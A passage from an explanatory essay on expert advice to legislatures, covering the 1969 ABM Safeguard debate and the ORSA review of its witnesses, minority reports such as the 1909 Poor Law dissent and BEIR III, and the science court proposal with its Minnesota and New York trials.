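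The opponents conceded that Minuteman would eventually become vulnerable if the Soviet build-up continued. They argued that enough submarines and bombers would survive to devastate the Soviet Union anyway, and that Safeguard could not protect the missiles. The system relied on a few large, expensive radars, which an attacker could destroy first.

They also argued that Safeguard would be useful only against a narrow range of Soviet missile numbers. If the Soviet Union had few SS-9s, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence, and if it had many, the attack would overwhelm Safeguard. Doty says the system's effectiveness peaked sharply at about 500 Soviet missiles, the number its supporters had chosen. Garwin thought the useful range might be only about 10 per cent wide. The Administration had suggested that the Soviet Union might build 50 SS-9s a year, and at that rate Soviet forces would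 pass through the range in about a year.

Garwin stressed that the Senate was voting on a particular system, and wrote that a climber who buys a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent "has every right to feel cheated". He pointed out that opponents had claimed a different, more specialised defence could protect the silos for less money. Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the Soviet threat, unlike the height of a cliff, was not fixed. They argued that Garwin was comparing a growing attack with a fixed defence, when the United States could expand Safeguard as the threat grew.

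Opposed interests therefore had much of the effect that the models predict. The supporters had good reason to describe the threat and little reason to dwell on the radars, and the opponents supplied the missing information. But each side mostly addressed its own question, and the senators had to combine the answers.

### A one-vote margin

In August 1969 the Senate tied on the critical vote, and the Vice-President's casting vote saved Safeguard by 51 to 50. Two years earlier Congress had funded a similar system almost without argument. In 1970, according to Doty, the opponents persuaded Senator Stennis that the remaining nationwide part of the plan was defective, and he led the effort to cut it. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a later retrospective, calls the debate "salutary", partly because it was the first to explore the technological arguments fully in public.

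It is impossible to say how many votes the scientists changed. Residents who did not want nuclear weapons near their homes had already turned missile defence into a political problem, and some senators may have used the technical objections to justify a decision made for other reasons. But the objections gave senators specific questions to ask the Pentagon, which they had lacked in 1968.

The competing survival figures cannot be tested because the attack never happened, but part of the forecast behind them could be checked. At the end of 1971, the Federation of American Scientists noted that there was still no confirmed Soviet test of the independently targeted warheads that the Administration had expected on the SS-9. This counted against the supporters' forecast but could not refute it, because the forecast was for 1975. The opponents' claim that a better defence of the silos was possible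 gained support earlier, partly from a panel that the Defense Department itself had appointed.

### The Pentagon's mixed panel

The Defense Department wanted to show that independent scientists supported Safeguard. Deputy Secretary David Packard told the Foreign Relations subcommittee that he had talked to people with no connection to the Pentagon, and named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky testified two days later that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and he called the decision to deploy Safeguard unwise.

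There was similar confusion about the President's Science Advisory Committee. Garwin, then a member, wrote in a letter that Foster told the Senate he had discussed Safeguard with the committee before the decision. Garwin says Foster brought it to the committee on 17 March 1969, three days after Nixon announced it.

Before the Administration asked for more sites in 1970, Foster did set up a proper review. He chose scientists on both sides, and by his own account more of them opposed Safeguard than supported it. He told them to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would do the job the Department wanted. He then told the subcommittee that they had concluded it would, but their report was confidential.

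Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the subcommittee's chairman to say that Foster had misrepresented them. The report, which the Department released in July 1970, stated that a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman was possible and recorded no consensus on whether Safeguard could protect the population from a Chinese attack.

The panel was well chosen by the usual test of balance, because Foster had deliberately included people who disagreed with him. But he controlled the only public account of its findings until two members contradicted him. Without them, the Senate would have had a misleading summary that carried the authority of a balanced panel. Foster had also picked a narrow question, since a system can do a specified job and still be a poor way of doing it. The panel's most useful finding was about the alternative.

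### A professional society judges the witnesses

In November 1969, after losing patience with his opponents, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine their professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to compare possible courses of action. Wohlstetter suggested that the society concentrate on the vulnerability of Minuteman and said it need not consider the whole range of issues. ORSA's council agreed within days and appointed a committee of six. Some of the scientists under investigation declined to take part.

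The committee's report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. It opened with about ten pages of guidelines for analysts, which were not very controversial. In a 63-page appendix, the committee criticised the ABM testimony. It found that Wohlstetter had done his calculations correctly and rebuked Rathjens for errors and biased assumptions. *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, in the Congressional Record, says the committee found Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards". It also says that Jerome Wiesner, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the physicist Steven Weinberg had presented calculations as official when they were not.

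Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg issued a 26-page reply. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971), they called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of. But Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to the President, congratulated ORSA's president on a "magnificent service" and predicted that experts would be more careful in future when they testified before Congress.

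The society's council had split over publication. The Federation counts eight votes for and five against, and notes that two of the eight had helped draft the report. Without those two, the vote would have been six to five. Doty says the council had 12 members, not 13, but agrees that five objected.

### The case against the review

Most critics first objected to the inquiry's scope. The committee examined whether Minuteman was vulnerable and almost ignored whether Safeguard would protect it, so it judged the opponents mainly on the subject they themselves considered less important. Douglas Brooks, who wrote to the journal as an operations analyst and praised the guidelines, thought the chosen framework was a serious professional misjudgement. In his view, the small differences in the survival figures did not matter, and a better inquiry might have blamed both sides for neglecting the purpose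 of the calculation.

Leslie Edie, ORSA's vice-president, replied that the committee had to limit its inquiry because examining all the testimony would have been far beyond its means. Near the end of the appendix, the committee had also admitted that the public debate had failed to deal with "a most fundamental issue", which was how much defence the country needed once its other surviving forces were counted. This is a fair defence of a limited study, but a weaker one when the study names individuals and faults their conduct, because readers will treat the part it examined as the whole.

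The committee also held Wohlstetter and Panofsky to different standards of proof. It accepted reprogramming as an assumption because Wohlstetter had not claimed that either country could do it yet, and its report spent nine pages on ways it might work. But Panofsky had argued that Soviet submarines could not realistically keep Minuteman in its silos by exploding warheads overhead while other missiles destroyed US bombers. The committee said that anyone who doubted this tactic had to consider every reasonable version of it and show that none would succeed.

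The committee then made a similar rule for the whole debate. Supporters of the ABM should show that it was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, while opponents should show that it was undesirable in all of them. Garwin objected that almost any insurance policy would pass the first test. A sensible buyer also asks how likely the accident is and what the policy costs.

Some of the opponents had double standards of their own. Hoeber and McGarvey pointed out that these opponents assumed the Soviet Union would be stuck with its existing hardware in judging whether Minuteman was in danger, but would use any feasible technology in judging whether it could defeat Safeguard. I think this is the best point in the review's favour, because it applies to the opponents' central argument and does not depend on whether Rathjens misread a chart.

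The procedure drew as much criticism as the findings. Doty compares the review to a trial without rules announced in advance or safeguards for the accused. Panofsky did not hear of the investigation until he received the report. The five dissenting council members objected that the committee had neither full access to the evidence nor the power to demand it, and that nobody had refereed the report. None of the six people the review faulted belonged to the society, but Edie argued that a profession may criticise outsiders who use its methods, as statisticians had criticised the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey. The journal's editor added that Rathjens had listed "operations analysis" among his specialities.

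The review did not settle the argument. Among the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions well, every opponent of the ABM criticised the report, and every supporter but one favoured it. Doty sympathised with the opponents and the count was informal, but opinion would have divided less neatly if the review had changed many minds. The review's guidelines were more useful than its verdicts. They called for analysts to report their main assumptions and show how far the results depended on them, and GAO suggested that the Defense Department adopt those reporting rules.

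### Does a hand-picked second panel add bias?

The main objection to competing panels is that whoever appoints the second panel will choose people who give the desired answer. The usual reply is that whoever appointed the first panel could have done the same. The three ABM cases support both claims.

| | Outside scientists, 1969 | Mixed Pentagon panel, 1970 | ORSA review, 1969–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
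| Who chose the experts | Mainly a Senate subcommittee | The Defense Department's research director | The society's council, at Wohlstetter's request |
| Main question | Will Safeguard work? | Will it do the Department's job? | Did the witnesses analyse Minuteman's vulnerability properly? |
| Evidence | Public figures and experience of government work | The Safeguard programme | The public debate, without full access or power to demand evidence |
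| What changed | Senators had a technical case against the plan | Opponents gained an official finding that a better defence was possible | Analysts gained reporting guidelines |
| How it looked later | Survival figures untestable, doubts about the design partly confirmed | Its members contradicted the official summary | Opinion divided along the original lines |

The reply is strongest for the outside scientists. Senator Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was openly sceptical of Safeguard, and the subcommittee's witness list suited his view. But the 1968 hearings had presented only one side. The President's Science Advisory Committee opposed Safeguard almost unanimously, but the Administration had asked the committee's members to keep their views confidential. A second group chosen for its opposition brought the Senate closer to the full range of informed opinion.

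The ORSA review shows the limits of the reply. Wohlstetter's opponents had been selective, but it was still unwise for a society of which he was a member to investigate them on the question he proposed. Even panels with opposed biases correct each other only when they address the same question.

A legislature that wants a second panel could therefore agree with both sides on the question to be answered before it appoints anyone, and require each panel to publish its assumptions in the same form. It could also let panel members correct any official summary of their work, and it could do all this without requiring them to be neutral.

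Doty preferred to bring the experts together. He rejected courtroom procedure for Congress (an idea that others later developed into the "science court") because a committee would have to master the technical details as a judge does. He proposed that committees hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists for each two-year Congress. The scientists would question witnesses, demand written answers to unresolved points and then give the committee their own assessment. While serving, they would stay out of public argument on the subjects before the committee.

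Doty had a precedent in two reports that the National Academy of Sciences wrote for a House committee in 1965 and 1967. The Academy chose panels with a range of views, and each member had to defend a paper in private before the others. Many of the papers changed considerably as a result, and the recommendations eventually formed the basis of a law reorganising the National Science Foundation. But those panels dealt with science funding and technological progress, and they could take their time. Doty wanted Congress to try the same method on a nuclear test ban early in its next session, before the hearings began. On the ABM, nearly every qualified expert had taken a side by the time the Senate asked for help.

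## What does a minority report add?

Two members of the Pentagon's 1970 missile-defence panel had to write to a senator to correct the official account of their findings. A minority report gives members a formal way to record their disagreement. Its value depends on who may write one, whether the dissenters have staff and data, whether the majority has to answer them, and where the dissent appears.

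### Writing a dissent

The US National Academies usually answer a question by convening a committee of 10 to 20 volunteer experts for six months to two years. The Academies' guide for these volunteers, revised in 2005 and reprinted in EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), gives each member the right to issue a dissenting opinion. Members should still strive for consensus unless that would substantially weaken their analysis. Most committees end up unanimous.

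A dissenter has seen the same evidence as the rest of the committee but has less help. The Academies' staff serve the committee as a whole and assemble its report, so a dissenter will probably have to write alone. Members must also keep drafts and deliberations confidential until publication, which stops a dissenter from seeking outside support. The committee must answer its anonymous reviewers in writing, even where it disagrees with them. The guide does not require the committee to answer a dissenting member in the same way, so the majority can leave a good objection unanswered.

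The National Academies can print a dissent inside the report itself. In a volume on research misconduct, the *Minority Statement* (1992) objected that the committee had not agreed on a definition of misconduct, although clear boundaries were one of the report's main goals. It also argued that the government should not intervene over mere error, sloppiness or incompetence. The dispute was partly about how far the state should supervise scientists, so better data would not have settled it. Without the dissent, readers might have mistaken the committee's answer for a technical finding.

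The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, a more recent statement, promises a range of perspectives among committee members and reviewers but does not mention dissenting opinions. The Academies may still allow them, but a new committee member would not learn that from this document.

### Four signatures against the Poor Law

Under Britain's Poor Law, local boards of guardians supported people with no other means, often in workhouses. In 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission to review the Poor Law system and unemployment relief. According to *The 1905 Royal Commission*, a history on a website about workhouses, the commission's 18 members included the secretary of London's Charity Organisation Society, the housing reformer Octavia Hill, Poor Law officials, clergymen and two socialists, George Lansbury and Beatrice Webb. The members split after investigating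 for four years.

The dissenters were Webb, Lansbury, the trade unionist Francis Chandler and the clergyman Russell Wakefield. *The Minority report of the Poor law commission* (Wakefield, Chandler and colleagues, 1909) proposed to break up the Poor Law altogether. Health authorities would look after the sick, education authorities would look after children, and the state would organise the labour market to reduce unemployment. Helen Bosanquet of the Charity Organisation Society led the majority's case. The majority also wanted to abolish the boards of guardians but would have kept a single authority for the destitute.

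Beatrice Webb had far more help than most dissenters. William Beveridge, later the architect of Britain's post-war welfare system, worked as a researcher on the report. She and her husband Sidney edited both parts for separate publication, and a national committee formed to campaign for the proposals printed its own edition, so readers could get the dissent without the majority's report.

Webb's minority report failed at first. According to Katwala (2009), which introduces a centenary volume, Webb did not win over the majority, the Liberal government rejected her plan and ignored even the modest reforms she had persuaded the majority to adopt, and the public campaign failed. LSE, the London university that the Webbs helped to found, also says the report was ignored at the time.

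The Poor Law minority report's reputation grew later. WordDisk's *Minority report (Poor Law)* quotes the historian Jose Harris as writing that accounts of modern social policy often pair the Royal Commission with Beveridge's 1942 plan for social insurance. Beveridge wrote that his plan "stemmed from what all of us had imbibed from the Webbs".

Beveridge's tribute is good evidence of influence, since he had worked on the earlier report and had no need to share the credit. But his plan relied on compulsory insurance contributions, which the Webbs had opposed. Parliament abolished the boards of guardians in 1929, as both reports had recommended, and ended the Poor Law in 1948, after two world wars and the rise of the Labour Party had changed British politics. Some of the minority's ideas would probably have become law without its report. The dissenters worked out an alternative in detail and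 kept it in print until politicians wanted one, but this did not help a member of Parliament who had to vote in 1910.

### Two dissents in opposite directions

In 1980 a National Academies committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation published its third report, BEIR III. The committee had to estimate how many cancers low doses of radiation cause, but much of the human evidence came from people who had received far higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings. Its members therefore had to extrapolate to low doses, and they could not agree on the shape of the curve relating dose to cancer risk.

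If a single hit on a cell can start a cancer, doubling the dose doubles the number of hits and therefore the risk. In this linear model, the extra risk from a dose *D* is *aD*. If a cancer needs two separate hits, the chance of both rises with the square of the dose, so the extra risk is *bD*². A linear-quadratic model adds the two, *aD* + *bD*², so the linear term dominates at low doses and the squared term at high ones.

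The choice of model has little effect on the predictions except at doses for which there are no data, where the effect is very large. Suppose that all three models predict one fatal cancer per 100 people at a dose of 100 units, and that the two terms of the linear-quadratic model contribute equally at this dose. The table shows the extra deaths that each model predicts per million people exposed.

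| Dose | Linear | Linear-quadratic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 units | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |
| 1 unit | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |

At the lowest dose the estimates differ by a factor of 100, and no feasible study could choose between them directly. If one person in five dies of cancer anyway, 100 extra deaths per million would raise the rate from 20 per cent to 20.01 per cent. For that difference to be even twice its standard error, researchers would have to compare two groups of

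4 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.0001² = 128 million people each

Edward Radford, the committee's chairman, favoured the linear model. When he presented an earlier version of the report to the press, another member, Harald Rossi, countered with a minority report. Rossi preferred the quadratic model, which put the risk considerably lower, and said that support for his view was growing within the committee. In the final version, many members preferred the linear-quadratic model, and Radford dissented.

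The 1980 report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation*, opens with a letter explaining the outcome to Douglas Costle, head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Whatever their own preferences, the members as a group agreed that the report treated each interpretation fairly. Radford and Rossi would not endorse it, even though it included both of their models.

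So the report already included every possibility the dissents raised. The dissents did show an official like Costle how strongly two specialists objected to the committee's treatment of the evidence, and that the dispute rested on one assumption. In the missile-defence debate, identifying the assumptions that separated the experts had taken years. With BEIR III, a regulator could calculate a safety limit under each model and see how much the limits differed.

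A pair of opposite dissents can also mislead readers by making the position between them look moderate and therefore sensible. The linear-quadratic curve lies in the middle because it is the sum of the other two, and its position there is not evidence that cells behave that way.

Official opinion later moved closer to Radford's view. The Institute of Medicine's *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) describes how Congress's atomic energy committee came to accept a linear model with no threshold during the 1960s. In such a model, no dose is low enough to be harmless. A later Academies committee, BEIR VII, also used a linear model for most cancers. But the National Academies' *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiations* (1998) noted that most laboratory work on chromosomes, cells and animal tumours had found a curved relationship between dose and effect. Calabrese and O'Connor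 (2014), in *Estimating Risk of Low Radiation Doses*, were still challenging BEIR VII's linear model 34 years after Radford and Rossi's dissents.

### How often experts use the right

Few experts who are allowed to dissent do so formally. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened panels on disputed medical questions and let them publish minority opinions alongside the majority's. Dang (2023) writes in *Minority Reports*, a philosopher's case for publishing scientific dissent, that the panels produced more than 160 reports but only three minority reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, also allows formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, though Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that this option is rarely used.

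These low numbers could mean that the experts agreed, that colleagues talked them out of dissenting, or that the majority rewrote the text to satisfy potential dissenters. The last happened in the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The organisers deliberately recruited believers and sceptics and promised to publish any substantial dissent as a supplement. Nobody needed to publish one, because the main paper could describe the remaining disagreements. Dang also quotes the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who expects the possibility of a public dissent to act as "a disciplining force" on committees. If Pamuk is right, counting published dissents understates what the right to dissent achieves, and experiments on group judgement are a better test of it.

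Dissent is much more common on the German Council of Economic Experts, five economics professors who report to the federal government on the economy. In *Minority Positions in the German Council of Economic Experts*, Potrafke (2013) counted 83 minority votes in all its reports from 1971 to 2011. By convention, the government chooses one member in consultation with the trade unions, one in consultation with the employers' association and three on their academic records. The union nominees cast 66 of the minority votes, the employers' nominees 11 and the other members six.

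| Body | What its rules allow | How often experts use them |
|---|---|---|
| US National Academies | Any committee member may issue a dissenting opinion | Most reports are unanimous |
| NIH consensus panels, 1977–2013 | A minority opinion alongside the majority's | Three minority reports in more than 160 |
| IPCC | A formal minority report on a summary for policymakers | Rarely |
| German Council of Economic Experts | Any member may dissent on individual issues in a report | 83 minority votes in 1971–2011 |

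The German total overstates the number of separate disputes, because a member can dissent on several points in one report. Hans-Jürgen Krupp, a union nominee, cast 17 minority votes on three reports in 1982 and 1983. Potrafke therefore also looked at whether each member dissented at all in a given year. Union nominees were about 70 percentage points more likely to do so than their colleagues. They held a fifth of the seats, and members dissented in 19 per cent of cases overall, so a union nominee dissented in roughly three years out of four and any other member in about one year out of 20.

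Potrafke concludes that members dissent partly to confirm their identity as supporters of the groups that nominated them. The union nominee may instead dissent because the other four economists on the Council think differently. To test this, Potrafke asked experts which members had held minority views, and the union effect remained after he allowed for their answers. But the measures of union nomination and minority views overlapped heavily, and one expert thought that only the union nominees had always been in a minority, so the data cannot fully separate the two explanations.

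Either way, a government that knows this record should learn little from another dissent by the union nominee. It would learn more if the union nominee agreed with everyone else one year, or if one of the three academic members dissented. A predictable dissent can still give good reasons. Union nominees were more open than their colleagues to a comprehensive minimum wage, and Germany introduced a national one in 2015. Potrafke measured who dissented but did not test who was right.

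One advantage of the German convention over a bare right to dissent is that it reserves a seat for someone likely to dissent. Otherwise, a government can avoid awkward minority reports by appointing people who agree. In the comment *Independent advice is more vital than ever*, Kraemer (2026), chief economist of the German bank LBBW, argues that anyone who really wants independent advice should welcome people who disagree with them.

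### A dissenting party is not a dissenting expert

Minority-party members of US House committees have similar rights, but they have them because voters elected them, regardless of what they know about the subject. They can call witnesses under the minority witness rule and file dissenting views, which the committee prints with its report on a bill. No reviewer checks whether the evidence supports these views, and a member may oppose a bill for reasons unrelated to evidence.

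The minority party is expected to object, so its objection alone is weak evidence that a bill rests on a mistake. It is less routine for an expert to disagree with colleagues after studying the same evidence. A minority party with little technical staff can draw questions from an expert's dissent and then call the dissenter as a witness. A German union nominee falls between a party objector and a dissenting expert, as a professional economist nominated by an organised interest.

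### Should experts speak with one voice?

Hulme sets out the traditional case for consensus. Scientists are supposed to follow rules of reasoning that lead from the same evidence to the same conclusion, so a split suggests that they stopped too early or let personal views affect their judgment. A legislator also has practical reasons to prefer a single answer. It takes less time to read, it is harder for a lobbyist to exploit, and it keeps cranks from appearing equal to people who have studied the subject. Dang, who favours minority reports, acknowledges evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy.

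Experts can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue in their 2010 paper *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that requiring unanimity does harm, because it encourages experts to feign agreement to protect the group's authority (extracts in Gibson 2015, *Scientists speaking with one voice*). A reader should have more confidence in a conclusion that has survived the objections of a capable minority.

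An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Ten experts each judge whether a claim is true, and each is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Suppose that in half of all such committees members say what they think, while in the other half everyone signs whatever the chair believes, and the chair is also right 70 per cent of the time. A legislator who starts with no opinion hears that a committee has unanimously endorsed the claim. Ten free experts rarely all agree, even when the claim is true (0.7¹⁰ is about 3 per cent), so the unanimous report almost certainly came from a committee that followed its chair. The odds that the claim is true are

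(0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 2.4 to 1

or about 71 per cent, barely better than the chair's opinion alone. If the committee had instead split eight to two in favour, the legislator would know that its members had spoken freely. The odds would be (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1.

The gap would be smaller if the experts tended to make the same mistakes, as they usually do. If the legislator knew that all committees let members dissent without penalty, unanimity would again be the strongest possible result. So a right to dissent can make an expert body more convincing even when nobody uses it, as long as outsiders believe members are free to use it.

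Beatty and Moore want to keep some form of consensus. They propose that members agree to let a position stand as the group's if the minority has had a fair hearing and the group reports the disagreement accurately. Most of the BEIR III committee did almost exactly this when they accepted the report as fair despite preferring different curves. Radford and Rossi's refusal shows that a minority may not accept that its hearing was fair, which limits the proposal.

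The best-known complaint that consensus has hidden a risk concerns sea level. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than agreement. They pointed to the summary of the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 but left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow rapidly into the sea (quoted at length in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*). Existing models could not represent that process, although the West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about five metres. The upper end of the range was lower than in the previous report, so a policymaker who read only the numbers would have thought the danger had shrunk.

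Oppenheimer and colleagues saw a precedent in research on the ozone layer. Scientists had projected ozone loss since 1974, but their models left out certain chemical reactions that most of them discounted. Some researchers worried about those reactions, but official assessments played the problem down until 1985. That year, other scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

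Other scientists disputed the sea-level criticism in a letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the article's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC's summary did mention that the ice sheets might contribute more. It may have left out a figure for this because nobody had a reliable one, in which case a dissenter would not have had one either. Even in 2021, the IPCC had low confidence about whether and how fast Antarctic ice might add substantially to sea level. But a dissenter could have put the warning next to the range. Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that caveats in the IPCC's long chapters were often cryptic in the summary or missing from it, and a dissent at the back of a thick report would be just as easy to miss.

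The risk that cranks will use minority reports depends partly on who sits on the committee. A minority report comes from a member whom the appointing body has already judged competent, so it gives no platform to outsiders. The Academies also screen members for financial conflicts of interest but accept that experts will have points of view. Dang expects fringe reports to be rare as long as members respond to reasons and care about the truth.

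Deliberate obstruction is harder to prevent. Tobacco companies showed how useful a few dissenting scientists can be to an industry that wants to delay regulation, and an official minority report would be more useful to such a company than an advertisement. Miller discusses the historian Naomi Oreskes's proposal to treat dissent as illegitimate when the dissenters act in bad faith and the consensus threatens their own or their sponsors' income. Legislators can look up a dissenter's income but can only guess at bad faith. Dang proposes that both sides sign their reports so that readers know who holds each view. She accepts that this may not be enough in a field that special interests have already captured, and that minority reports may be the wrong tool there.

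## Can a formal debate between scientists settle disputed facts?

A minority report records a disagreement, but the majority doesn't have to answer it. In a formal expert debate, each side must answer the other in front of a judge. The most ambitious plan for such debates was the science court, which Arthur Kantrowitz of the Avco Everett Research Laboratory proposed in *Science* in 1967. Scientist-judges would rule on disputed facts and leave the policy to politicians. A presidential task force designed a court in 1976, but the full test it wanted never took place, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments and one failed attempt in Minnesota.

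### Ten years of planning

Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which depend partly on new science and partly on politics or morals. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that he distrusted scientific committees, the usual source of advice, because their members often arrived with their minds made up and the public could not hold them to account. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones, stop the same people from acting as both advocate and judge, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination to his proposal, along with a group of distinguished scientists who would devote themselves to judging.

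In *The Science Court*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (1993) recalls reaching a similar idea independently. He had compared the disputes over nuclear power and over fluoride in drinking water, and found that the opposing experts did not address each other's arguments. Kantrowitz persuaded Gerald Ford's administration to set up a task force and got Mazur a place on it. Much of the evidence on the later trials comes from these two men. Both wanted a trial, although Mazur was never sure that a permanent court would be worthwhile.

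Kantrowitz preferred the name "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but in February 1976 a journalist wrote a snide article about the "science court" and that label stuck. Critics soon wrote about a "supreme court" of science.

*Science* published the task force's design that August. In September about 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic and, by Mazur's account, ended up endorsing a trial. Kantrowitz thought most participants had supported him, but *Nature* reported that "nothing was really decided".

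By January 1977, 28 leading figures from scientific organisations had endorsed a test. Jimmy Carter, who became president that month, had supported the general principle before taking office, but his administration had other priorities and the plan faded. Kantrowitz later complained that politicians and scientists in Washington had paid lip service to new procedures without wanting an institution they might not control. He may have been right, although new presidents often drop their predecessors' projects for more ordinary reasons.

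### How a case would have run

The task force wanted issues that mattered for public policy and whose facts experts disputed. The first step was to turn the issue into factual questions. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, uses the sweetener saccharin as an example. Whether to ban saccharin is a political question, so the court would instead ask whether it causes cancer in people, and if so, to what degree and under what circumstances.

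Each side would have a case manager, who would act as its barrister. Interested groups would submit proposals, and the court would choose among them much as a government chooses contractors. The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields. In a dispute over saccharin, they might include a statistician and a kidney specialist, but nobody who had published on sweeteners. Kantrowitz hoped such judges could follow the evidence without already having an opinion on it. A neutral referee would keep order.

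Each case manager would then submit a list of factual statements with supporting documents. The judges would remove value preferences, the other side would accept or challenge each statement, and the referee would try to settle differences that were only about wording. In Mazur's view, the task force's most important addition was to ask for a list of the relevant facts that both sides accepted. That list would be useful even if the case went no further. In the missile-defence debate, such an exchange could have shown senators which assumptions separated Wohlstetter's survival figure from Rathjens's.

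Only the challenged statements would go to a public hearing, where the two sides would cross-examine each other under looser rules than a court's. Martin, a law professor, considered this exchange the most valuable part of the legal model. He found it frustrating to read two learned discussions that reached opposite conclusions and never answered each other's arguments.

Finally, the judges would publish a report listing the statements both sides accepted, the judges' opinions on the challenged ones, the questions nobody could yet answer, and suggestions for research. The report would have no legal force, and the judges would not say in it whether to ban saccharin.

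### Why Minnesota never held one

In 1973 two electric utilities announced a 172-mile high-voltage line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because they thought it would be unsightly there, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. So the utilities proposed to run it diagonally across farmers' fields, according to Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a set of news reports from 1978. The political scientist Paul Wellstone told radio station WFMT that the protest began in 1974, after a young farmer discovered by accident that the line would cross his land.

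Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff saw three issues: how much the utilities were paying the farmers, whether they had followed the law in choosing the route, and whether the line was a danger to health. The staff thought the courts and the legislature should deal with payment and procedure. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court to consider the health question, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

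Governor Perpich and the utilities wanted to limit the court to health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the state needed the line, whether another route was possible, how the line would affect farming and whether the utilities should be able to take land by compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

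Wellstone and the physicist Barry Casper interviewed the protesters and concluded that health had never been their main concern. The farmers objected to sacrificing their land, without their consent, for a public need they doubted. They talked about health partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements steered them towards it, and partly because an uncertain danger helps a protest attract supporters. A science court could therefore have answered the health question correctly without ending the dispute.

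Casper was not a neutral observer. He ran for lieutenant governor on the issue in 1978, and his running mate, the farmer Alice Tripp, was among the protesters who went to jail, according to *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980). One of the governor's assistants insisted that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised. But the farmers' terms for taking part support Casper and Wellstone, because they required more than a hearing on health alone.

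Kantrowitz replied that a broader forum was possible as long as the science court dealt only with the factual questions in each issue. The court could have examined forecasts of electricity demand, for instance, which bear on whether the state needed the line, but no forecast could have settled whether that need justified taking the land.

He also pointed out that the governor lacked the power to make people take part. Other supporters blamed the timing, since the dispute was already far advanced when Perpich suggested a court. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the controversy was among scientists, but not after it had reached the public.

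### What the smaller trials found

Mazur tested the exchange of factual statements, without a court, in a dispute over similar power lines in New York State. He refereed between Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, two scientists who thought the lines were hazardous, and four experts who did not. The two sides had been arguing in public for about three years with almost no direct contact. Mazur, Marino and Becker later described the exercise in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (1981).

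Becker and Marino began with three claims: that the lines' electric and magnetic fields can cause biological effects in people, that such effects are likely, and that nobody can show them to be harmless. Most of their opponents replied that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no clear threshold, and no study can prove that an effect never occurs.

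The revised list was much more specific, so a study could now provide evidence against its claim. The claim was that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line would be more likely than similar unexposed people to show differences in growth, stress, the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and behaviour. The list included indicators for each of these, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time.

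One of the opponents saw a remaining loophole. If the named indicators showed nothing, Becker and Marino could ask for others, so the list needed to be complete. Even a complete list would have needed another rule. The revised version names 18 indicators. Suppose the line has no effect and a study tests each indicator at the usual 5 per cent level. If the indicators are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is

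1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60

The real figure would be lower, because measures such as blood pressure and heart disease tend to be correlated. The two sides would still have to agree in advance how many differences would count as an effect.

The exchange completely resolved one disagreement. Becker and Marino had thought one of their opponents considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but this expert told Mazur he had never held that view. Mazur recalled in 1993 that the opponents generally found the second list much improved, but the 1981 account is less favorable. In it, one expert still called the list "almost impossible to judge", two found it specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment.

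Mazur could not persuade the experts who thought the lines safe to debate the revised claims. Some feared that a public hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. One worried that a court might contradict bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. In every trial, Mazur saw that the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed.

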